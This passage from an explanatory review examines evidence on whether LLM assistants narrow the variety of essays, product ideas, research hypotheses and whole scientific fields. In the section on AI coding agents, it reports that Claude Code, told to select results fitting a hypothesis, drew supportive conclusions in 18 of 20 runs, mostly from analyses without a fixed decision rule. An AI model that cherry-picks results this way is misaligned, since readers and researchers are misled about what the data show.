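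These differences are in the essays' scores, not their arguments. Two essays about car-free cities could both get a 4 for depth even if one supports them and the other opposes them. The variance would fall if all the weak essays in a class improved to the level of the best, which few teachers would object to. The study shows that a prompt can change how much scores vary, but not that it would lead a class to think of a wider range of arguments.

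### Several assistants, or a warning about the obvious answer

Using more than one LLM may also help. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people who had both GPT-5.2 and Claude wrote essays whose key points were about as varied as those of people with no assistant (0.737 compared with 0.735). Their essays improved in quality about as much as with one assistant. But the difference in variety between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

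The two assistants also had different roles. For an opinion essay, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The experiment therefore can't show whether the second model or the division of labour was responsible for the result, and a single LLM playing both roles might do as well. More people also felt overwhelmed or confused when they had two assistants.

Another way to divide the work is to let people choose the problem and have the LLM look for solutions. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 product ideas from students and asked it for different solutions to the same problems. The results scored 0.74 on a scale where higher means more varied, compared with 0.68 when GPT-4o also chose the problems and 0.77 for the students' own ideas. No students took part in this test, so it is unclear whether people who work this way would keep finding varied problems.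 Changing the LLM's output, for example by mixing ideas from several companies' models, can also restore much of the variety.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a system that shows users which answers an LLM gives most often. It asks a small open model the same question 12 times and plots the answers on a map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. Users can move a slider to get text further from that zone. In automated tests, this made the generated text 85% to 167% more diverse. Eleven of the 16 people who tried the system said they would use its strongest setting for several tasks, while three said the same of ordinary output.

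The system's text became more diverse, but 16 people are too few to show whether users' own ideas would too. Avoiding the most common answer could also produce a new cluster of similar ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave an LLM increasingly eccentric instructions, its ideas became less like the students' ideas but were still similar to one another. A warning about the obvious answer would be most useful if it led people to think of their own alternative instead of asking the same LLM for a less obvious one.

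### From crowd workers to scientists

None of these experiments tested working researchers choosing their own hypotheses. The participants were mostly freelance writers, online survey workers and volunteers, who spent a few minutes on a task that needed no special training. Kumar and colleagues note that their participants worked mainly for the pay and had five minutes per essay. They also note that the results may not carry over to longer projects.

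Expertise could weaken the effect, because specialists can recognize stale suggestions and are less likely to need suggestions at all. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas did little to improve the most creative writers' ratings, so people like them have less to gain from following an LLM. But those writers asked for AI ideas as often as the others. Scientists may also consult an LLM out of habit or to save time, even when it doesn't improve their ideas.

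The tasks also made overlap unusually likely, because everyone in a group answered the same few questions. Two laboratories that each give an LLM their own unpublished data, a failed experiment or a particular set of papers should get more varied suggestions than two people asking about a brick and a fan. The risk of overlap is greatest when many researchers ask a general question, such as which problems in their field are worth studying.

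Any convergence might fade over months, because a scientist has time to test a suggestion, argue about it with colleagues and drop it, none of which is possible in five minutes. But an idea that a scientist keeps past the first week may determine what a laboratory does for years, so even a slight convergence at the start could have lasting effects.

Scientists also have a reason to differ from one another, which the participants lacked. Doshi and Hauser, for example, paid no bonus for creativity, and nobody lost anything by writing a story like someone else's. Competition for credit should lead researchers to pursue different ideas, but only if they know what their rivals are doing. The nine inventors of the Build-a-Breeze Castle couldn't have known about one another, and laboratories can't see what a chatbot has suggested to their competitors.

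The value of the lost variety may also differ between product design and science. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 products that potential customers most wanted to buy, and the student ideas least like anything it had proposed tended to be less popular. A company might not lose much by missing those ideas. But customers can say at once whether they would buy a product, while the value of an odd hypothesis may become clear only after years of testing.

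A research funder could run a more relevant experiment. It could invite several hundred scientists in one field to apply for small grants and give a random half an LLM to use while choosing a hypothesis. It could then put all the hypotheses into the same format and count the different ones in each half. Funding the projects would give the applicants a real stake and later show which hypotheses held up. The hard part would be keeping the other half from using their own chatbots, as some reviewers at ICML 2026 did despite the ban.

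## Do AI models propose a narrower range of research ideas than scientists do?

In the most direct comparisons, AI models do propose a narrower range of ideas than scientists. LLMs that start from the same literature as scientists mostly propose a few kinds of idea, while published papers are spread more evenly. The evidence is weaker on how well this holds for scientists' unpublished ideas. Better prompts can recover some of the lost variety.

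Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study with more than 100 researchers in language technology, gave an early hint that LLMs' ideas may lack variety. Reviewers rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but many of the thousands of ideas it generated were duplicates. The LLM's ideas were also less feasible, according to *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LLM's early advantage narrowed in a later study, in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out both the LLM's and the experts' ideas.

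### New ideas from the same earlier papers

Chen and colleagues compared whole sets of ideas. They used 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and the rest from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. For each paper, an LLM identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to its idea. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea.

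Another LLM labelled every idea by which of seven kinds of research gap it was meant to fill. Invented examples from honeybee research can illustrate each kind.

| Kind of gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two field trials of one insecticide disagree |
| Missing explanation | Nobody knows why some infested hives survive |
| Narrow scope | All the results come from mild climates |
| Missing evidence | There is no reliable way to count mites in a living hive |
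| Disconnected work | Virologists and nutrition researchers ignore each other's results |
| Failure or risk | A mite treatment sometimes kills the queen |
| Limited resources | Inspecting a hive takes too long |

A second label described the kind of work proposed, again with seven options: combining existing work, extending a method to new conditions, making a method more reliable, deriving a theory, measuring something, building something, or searching for the best solution. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them, although they had used the same papers to refine the categories.

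| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap is disconnected work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is combining existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy, kinds of gap | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Normalized entropy, kinds of work | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The papers' entropy of 0.926 is equivalent to about 6 equally common kinds of gap, while the models' scores are equivalent to 3 to 4.5. The difference is smaller for kinds of work, where the most varied model comes fairly close to the papers.

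Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the published ideas. It was "replace" in 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the published ones. The models tended to join two popular techniques, while scientists more often changed one faulty part of a method.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the published papers for naming a precise obstacle and avoiding stock phrases, but nearly half of its ideas were still attempts to connect separate work.

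### Is it fair to compare model ideas with published papers?

Scientists publish only some of their ideas. A scientist may have five ideas, drop three, fail with the fourth and publish the fifth. If proposals to connect two literatures fail more often than others, or reviewers like them less, scientists may have many more such ideas than you would expect from their papers.

This selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. Even for the model that proposed connections least often, other kinds of idea would need to be about 6.5 times as likely as connections to be published. Nobody has measured the real ratio. Comparing the models' ideas with scientists' rejected grant applications would be a good start.

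The models also knew less than the scientists, who could draw on their own data, failed experiments and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving two models summaries of the full earlier papers instead of abstracts. The models' ideas became less varied with the summaries. On a sample of 1,000 papers, the number of ideas for connecting separate work rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen3-8B and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the summaries could not supply what scientists know from their own laboratories.

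The wording of the prompt may also matter. The original prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", which encourages it to connect ideas. With a more neutral prompt, the share of connecting ideas fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even with the neutral prompt, the models had to propose one idea based on a handful of papers, and connecting the papers is an obvious way to do that, whereas scientists often start from a puzzling result.

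The size of the gap also depends on the field. In machine learning, connecting separate work motivated 59% to 82% of the models' ideas and 14% of the papers. For *Nature Communications*, it motivated 24% to 54% of the models' ideas and 10% of the papers. The direction of the difference is therefore much more certain than any single percentage.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

Zhong and colleagues gave models more freedom to find their own starting point. They built LLM agents, programs in which an LLM plans, searches and revises over many steps. The agents worked in four areas of AI research and could search 30,000 to 95,000 papers per area, none published after 2025. Zhong and colleagues compared sets of 300 proposals with papers that scientists published in the first eight months of 2026.

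An LLM judge compared each proposal with the ones most similar to it on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The diversity score is the share of these points on which a proposal matched none of the similar ones, with more weight on points that papers rarely share. In research on automating science, human papers scored 88%. Proposals from Qwen3.8-27B scored 18% when the agents knew only the area and 59% when each agent also received a topic.

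No set of AI proposals reached the human score in any of the four areas. The comparison may even have favoured the models, because the human sets were several times larger and a paper in a larger set is more likely to have a close match.

Once they had topics, agents built on four of the six models cited literature up to three times as diverse as the human papers did, but their ideas still overlapped more than those in the human papers. The agents also matched human papers far more often on the research problem than on how to solve it.

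Unusual proposals might still be opportunities that scientists had missed. To test this, eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. For expected success, proposals with no matching paper averaged 47 out of 100, while papers with no matching proposal averaged 72. When a proposal and a paper matched, the averages were closer, at 54 for the proposals and 69 for the papers.

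These ratings suggest that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas. But in 86% of the reviews of AI proposals, the reviewer correctly identified the proposal as AI-generated, so expectations about AI may have lowered the scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, and reviewers can undervalue an idea because it is unfamiliar. The six models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so these results may not apply to the best models now available.

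### Asking ten models instead of one

Bisht and colleagues tested how much asking several LLMs instead of one increases the variety of ideas, using twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 biology papers, and wrote ten new hypotheses for each paper in separate attempts. The table shows the effective number of ideas (Vendi score) in sets of ten.

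| Ten hypotheses from | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Attempts about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models added less than one effective hypothesis. For scale, even hypotheses about ten unrelated papers score well below ten on this measure (last row).

The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that scientists would have proposed more varied hypotheses. The prompt asked for a single sentence addressing a gap identified in the paper. Ten biologists following the same instruction might also have written similar hypotheses.

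*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a broader study that has been disputed, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, and many of the metaphors compared time to a river. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but this gap doesn't show that the models lack creativity, because answers to unrelated requests would differ however creative the models were.

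In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as convergence. Much of the similarity therefore came from answering the same question.

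Some convergence remained, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran their own test with 15 newer models, in which 80.5% of the metaphors for time used a river, but time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. Neither group collected human answers.

The same caution applies to Bisht and colleagues, who used the same embedding model. Hypotheses from different companies' models had a similarity of 0.64 in materials science and 0.69 in biology, slightly below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The requests differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but similarity this high doesn't prove that two hypotheses are the same. The comparison between one model and ten is more reliable, because both sets of hypotheses concern the same paper. It shows that changing models adds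 little variety, even if the effective numbers are too low.

### Why different models give similar answers

Part of the explanation is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and text written by other LLMs may contribute, though they can't confirm this because companies keep the details of their training data private. Bisht and colleagues point out that scientific papers are a biased sample of what scientists know. Failed experiments and practical laboratory knowledge are rarely published, so a model asked for new battery materials may favour the families of materials that already dominate the literature.

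Training on people's preferences then rewards typical answers. Bisht and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues showing that this training reduces the diversity of a model's output. The essay experiment with GPT-3 and InstructGPT also suggested this. However, Bisht and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of preference training from that of shared data.

Models would repeat answers even without these pressures, because each answer is drawn from the same probability distribution. Suppose an LLM is asked what causes winter deaths in bee colonies, and its answer is mites 60% of the time, insecticide 20%, fungicide 10% and poor diet 10%. Two researchers who ask separately will get the same answer 42% of the time.

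A group of people can produce varied ideas even when each member is predictable. A virologist who always blames mites and a toxicologist who always blames insecticide are each more repetitive than this LLM, but they never give the same answer. Xu and colleagues report that Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) identify two barriers to diversity in LLM ideas. One is that separate attempts by an LLM do not divide up knowledge as different people do, and the other is fixation, or getting stuck on an early idea.

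In a study of product ideas by Terwiesch and colleagues, the diversity of GPT-4o's ideas was 0.68 when it wrote them in long lists, but 0.45 when it wrote each one in a separate session. Within a list, the model's earlier ideas are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate sessions are closer to what happens when many researchers each ask a chatbot once.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily widen the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues turned on the "thinking" mode of two models, which makes them reason at length before answering. The share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

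### When AI agents vary their methods as much as people

The strongest counter-evidence comes from data analysis. In an earlier project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed it 20 times from scratch, and the researchers compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

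| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical analyses per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Median similarity of two analyses | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

Similarity here is the number of choices two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The choices include which countries to study and which statistical method to use. Claude Code ran about three times as many analyses as the human teams, and these differed from one another as much as the human ones did. Codex matched the human teams only in the number of analyses. Its analyses were much more similar to one another than the human ones were, though the researchers conclude that it also matched human diversity.

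Both agents also explored some choices less than people did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, for example, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. But Claude Code often used two measures of immigration together in its main analysis, which none of the sampled human teams did. Adding an agent to a human group could therefore widen the group's range of methods, even if a group of only agents would miss some options.

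Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish the design of an analysis (its data, measurements and statistical methods) from its verdict (the conclusion drawn from the resulting estimates). Varied designs are useful because they test whether a result depends on one particular choice. For the verdict, researchers need a fixed rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant. Without one, they can run many analyses and pick the conclusion they like.

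The agents' conclusions were easier to influence than their estimates. In the ordinary version of the task, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. The share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

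Most of the change came from runs with no explicit rule set in advance. Twelve of the 20 runs with the new prompt were of this kind, and at least ten of those ended in a supportive verdict. Codex's results changed much less, from three supportive verdicts to five.

A single instruction led nearly all of Claude Code's 20 analyses to support the same conclusion, even though their methods varied. A reader who saw only the conclusions would not know that the instruction had produced the agreement.

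The study covers one question in social science, and the researchers supplied both the hypothesis and the data. It is good evidence that AI agents can test the same hypothesis in different ways. It can't show whether the agents would have come up with different hypotheses, and it is at that stage that the other studies find the narrowing.

### Getting more variety from models

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to make LLM product ideas more varied. The figures below are for sets of 100 ideas, except the human set, which had 200. The single-model results are from GPT-4o, released in 2024.

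| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas, then diversify them | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.58 |

A persona describes someone whose viewpoint the model should take, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. A constraint might require the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. Both give the model different starting points, which partly replaces the variety that comes from people knowing different things. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of them had the same supposedly bold features, such as added scents.

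Pooling looks more effective in this table than it did in Bisht and colleagues' experiment, but much of its success came from including models that already scored well. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the four, scored 0.756 alone, and the pool scored 0.763. A company already using GPT-4 Turbo would therefore gain almost nothing by pooling, though one using the weakest model would gain a lot.

Generating more ideas also helped with products. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.55 to 0.48 and was still falling, although GPT-4o had difficulty matching the most unusual student ideas. Zhong and colleagues found less benefit from generating more research proposals. When they expanded some sets to 4–17 times their original size, the overlap with human papers levelled off well below the human level.

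Simple instructions can also make newer models' answers more varied. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for stories, slogans and new uses for objects, but not for research ideas. Telling the models to make each answer stand out from others they might give raised the average distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06, used only about 10% more computation and did not lower automated quality scores. Having the model first plan five broad directions, then dividing the answers equally among them, worked better still.

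To be useful to scientists, a remedy must also produce ideas that suit the person asking. Xu and colleagues first had Claude Haiku suggest one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. Only two pairs of researchers received nearly the same idea, so even brief personal information may prevent most outright duplication. The researchers in each pair worked in similar areas, and both pairs' suggestions concerned uncertainty in medical image analysis.

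Xu and colleagues then built a system that coordinates suggestions across a group. It writes a detailed profile of each researcher, generates several directions and has an LLM score how well each one fits. It then assigns the directions one at a time, each time choosing the researcher $r$ and direction $d$ with the highest value of

$$\text{fit}(r,d) - \lambda \times \text{similarity to the closest direction already assigned}.$$

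The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the system penalizes repetition. Suppose two bee researchers both have fit scores of 0.80 for a mite project, and the second also has a score of 0.78 for a diet project. Once the system has given the first researcher the mite project, even a small penalty for repeating it is enough for the system to give the second the diet project.

In a test with 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a suggested research direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.70 when the model received only brief profiles of the researchers. Detailed profiles and a choice of directions reduced it to 0.66, and adding the penalty for similarity to other suggestions reduced it to 0.61. The average fit score hardly changed, but an LLM judged the fit, and the researchers did not pursue the projects. The penalty also requires a single system to keep a record of what it has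 suggested to everyone, so it could not stop two laboratories from getting the same idea from different companies' chatbots.

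## Are whole fields studying fewer topics?

Papers that use AI as a research method cover a slightly narrower range of topics than other papers in the same disciplines. This does not mean the disciplines themselves are narrowing. Studies that track fields over time find that computer science papers have been growing more alike in topic since well before LLMs, but find little sign of this in physics, mathematics or biomedicine.

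The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But as a group, the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics.

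### How Hao and colleagues compared the papers

Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to find the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its first examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. They then used it to find other venues that publish mostly AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. On 1,320 papers labelled by experts, it had an F1 score of 0.875 (the scale runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed papers and false alarms). It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI-augmented, meaning the research used a method such as a neural network.

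An embedding model then turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. For a sample of papers with embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and average $c$, the knowledge extent is

$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert ,$$

the distance from the centre of the sample to its farthest paper. In each discipline, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, compared their knowledge extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. They kept the samples equal because a larger one is more likely to include a distant paper. The AI papers had the smaller median extent in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

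Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same original paper cite one another. Ten such papers could cite one another at most 45 times, so nine citations among them would be 20% engagement. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cited an AI paper. They describe popular AI topics as "lonely crowds", where many people work on the same thing without building on each other's results.

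They attribute this to AI drawing researchers to problems with plenty of data. A bee researcher with 100,000 labelled photographs of mites can train a neural network on them, but one studying why a single wild colony survived the winter has no such dataset. Hao and colleagues found that researchers' use of AI on a topic was related to the availability of data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. In Scientific American, Messeri and Crockett say that questions suited to AI could crowd out others, partly because of higher productivity.

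### What the 4.63% can and cannot show

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, but they compared AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI. A random sample of 1,000 papers from their data would include only seven or eight AI papers, too few to change the sample's range of topics much. Additional AI papers narrow science as a whole only if researchers give up other topics to write them, and the comparison can't show whether they do.

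Part of the gap may come from shared vocabulary. An AI paper about tumours and an AI paper about earthquakes both mention training data and neural networks, which brings their embeddings closer together. Any set of papers chosen for a common method might look narrower than the rest. Comparing AI papers with papers that use, say, electron microscopes would help show how much of the 4.63% gap is specific to AI.

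Knowledge extent also depends on a single paper in each sample, the one farthest from the centre. Suppose ten bee papers are placed on a line by topic. If nine are about mites, at position 0, and one is about beekeeping in medieval monasteries, at position 10, the centre is at 1 and the extent is 9. If the ten papers are instead spread evenly from 0 to 10, they are far more varied, but the centre is at 5 and the extent is only 5. Repeating the sampling 1,000 times makes it unlikely that one odd paper produced the result, and the AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate entropy measure. The direction of the difference is therefore more believable than its size.

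But Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing an AI paper have a knowledge extent 3.46% wider, on average, than papers citing a non-AI paper, so AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower follow-up work. This wider range may also explain some of the lower engagement. Researchers counting beetles, blood cells and craters could all cite the same method for counting mites in photographs but have no reason to cite each other.

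Hao and colleagues argue that work is being duplicated, based on a comparison of 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper. The closest pairs that did not cite each other were 77% closer together than the closest pairs that did. But about ten times as many pairs did not cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer by chance. The median pair that did not cite each other was 18% farther apart than the median pair that did.

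The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't establish causes either. When they compared scientists with similar early careers, those who used AI still published more. But a well-funded laboratory can more easily hire a machine learning specialist, and it can also publish more papers without one.

The study's main limitation as evidence about chatbots is that most of the AI it covers is older machine learning. The most common methods include support vector machines, a technique for sorting data into classes, and the neural networks used to recognize images. LLMs are also among the common methods, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the years since 2023 preliminary. A biologist who gets a hypothesis from ChatGPT and tests it with ordinary experiments would count as not using AI, as would most authors who use LLMs to polish their prose.

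The study also leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI instead of applying it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) includes both in an analysis of 227 million works from 46 fields. An LLM read the abstracts and identified works that used AI methods. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher for AI-based works than for others. The gap was smaller in computer science but in the same direction.

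This result does not depend on embeddings or on the farthest paper, so it supports the claim that AI work is more concentrated. It is weaker evidence if some of the topic categories are defined by AI, such as the use of AI to detect cancer. Abstracts also often omit AI use. In about 348,000 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. The papers that both studies treat as not using AI therefore include many that do.

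### AlphaFold and the less-studied proteins

AI seems to have had the opposite effect in structural biology, the study of protein shapes. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicts shapes from genetic sequences, and in July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions.

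Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used this release as a natural experiment. They followed research on 570,000 proteins, 8% of which already had an experimentally determined structure. AlphaFold added little information about those, so they serve as a control group. Basic research on the other proteins increased by between 15% and 40% relative to the control group, with larger effects later in the period. The new papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that it helped cause the increase.

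Hill and Stein found no similar increase in early drug research, specifically in experiments that test whether possible drugs bind to the newly predicted proteins, although these data were noisy and covered only three years. Biologists may first need to learn what the proteins do.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change among scientists who determine protein structures by experiment. Before AlphaFold2, the share of their work on new kinds of protein fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made confident predictions. Attention to previously neglected human genes also rose by 29% relative to 2020 in studies that use protein structures.

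The evidence on these experimenters is mixed. Hill and Stein describe a 2026 study by Qian that found structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially proteins of little use to other researchers.

Sun and colleagues explain the broadening with a model in which researchers choose the project with the highest expected payoff. The AI's effect on that choice depends on how much it raises the chance of success on familiar projects compared with novel ones. In the invented example below, a success is worth 1 on a familiar protein and 2.5 on a novel one, and both projects require the same resources.

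| | Chance of success, familiar | Chance of success, novel | Expected payoff, familiar | Expected payoff, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| AI that helps most with familiar proteins | 75% | 22% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| AI that helps most with novel proteins | 66% | 32% | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Both tools make both projects more likely to succeed, but only the second tool gives researchers a reason to choose the novel protein. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold is this kind of tool, because it learned physical regularities that also hold for proteins unlike those scientists had already studied.

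This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' explanation. If researchers favor topics where data are available, a tool that produces useful data about neglected proteins should lead them to study those proteins. Hao and colleagues call for AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data, and the University of Chicago, where one of them works, suggests incentives for research in areas where data are scarce.

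AlphaFold may be an unusual case, however. It gave predictions for nearly every known protein to everyone at once, and biologists could check them by experiment. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, regard AlphaFold as a strong aid to design and contrast it with tools that generate research questions, whose effects are subtler. An LLM that suggests hypotheses is closer to those tools.

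More capable AI might also have a different effect from the machine learning in Hao and colleagues' data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes two economic models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only once AI passes some threshold of capability. If the models are right, a trend from the era of image classifiers may not hold for the LLMs of 2026.

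### Narrowing before LLMs

Concern about narrowing is older than chatbots. In *Electronic publication and the narrowing of science and scholarship* (2008), James Evans, a co-author of Hao and colleagues' study, analyzed 34 million articles and found that as more journals became available online, researchers cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles. Evans suggested that people who search online quickly find the prevailing opinion, while those who leaf through printed volumes come across things they were not looking for. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault disputed the finding in 2009, reporting that citations had become more widely spread.

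*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most cited papers tended to stay the same, and new papers had trouble attracting wide attention. This may be because nobody can read everything, so people rely on the works that everyone knows. If so, a large increase in the number of papers could entrench the established ones, even if the additional papers contain new ideas.

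Researchers dispute whether papers have also become less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) scored a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, and found that disruptiveness has declined steeply since 1945. Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that the decline comes largely from faulty records. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest score, and older papers are more likely to have none recorded. Park and colleagues maintain that the decline remains after correcting for this.

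According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology* describe a "production-progress gap", in which the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. They expect AI to widen the gap by speeding up production without removing what holds back progress. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* similarly argues that LLMs are probably worsening old problems more than creating new ones.

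### Topics since 2022

If LLMs had quickly narrowed whole fields, the trend in topic diversity should have changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for such a change in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They counted how often each scientific term appeared in each paper, then measured the average distance between pairs of papers. The distance is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common.

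| Discipline | Topic diversity, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Physics | Almost flat |
| Mathematics | Almost flat |
| Computer science | Steady decline, slightly slower since 2021 |
| Health and life sciences | Apparent sharp decline after 2022, mostly due to standard wording |

Such a measure can mislead in the health and life sciences, where papers increasingly include the same statements about licences, data and who did what. These statements make two papers look similar even if one is about asthma and the other about yeast. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock terms, most of the decline disappeared. They attribute the decline in computer science to a real shift of interest towards deep learning and generative AI. AI is the subject of much of this work, so the narrowing doesn't show that using AI as a tool limits what computer scientists study.

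An average over pairs of papers can also miss the loss of rare topics. Suppose 95% of a field's papers are spread evenly over ten large topics and the other 5% over fifty tiny ones. Two random papers share a topic 9% of the time. If all fifty tiny topics vanish and their researchers move to the large ones, that figure rises only to 10%, even though the field has gone from sixty topics to ten. The flat lines for physics and mathematics are therefore good evidence against a large shift towards a few popular topics, but weak evidence on whether rare topics are disappearing.

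*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found signs of broader research among 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 to 2.8, well above the earlier trend.

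Individual scientists can broaden their work without making the field more diverse. If one bee researcher studies mites, another studies diet, and each takes up the other's topic, each now studies two topics but the field still has two. Zheng and colleagues therefore also looked at how papers were distributed over more than 3,000 topics. In the major fields, papers became more evenly spread across topics after 2022.

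LLMs may have had little to do with this. Zheng and colleagues found that authors whose papers showed more signs of LLM writing already worked in more fields before 2023. The difference grew afterwards, so LLMs may have helped them move into more fields. But people who like to explore may also be quicker to adopt new tools, and the researchers do not claim to have found a cause.

These trends are also relevant to the fear of a feedback loop. Popular topics produce more data and text, which makes AI more useful for studying them and LLMs more likely to suggest them, and this attracts still more researchers. A strong loop should make fields narrow faster over time. Bekkerman and colleagues' data showed no sign of this up to 2025, and even the decline in computer science had slowed slightly. But research often takes years to publish, so many papers from 2025 were started before LLMs could help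 much in choosing a topic.

### More papers from a wider range of sources

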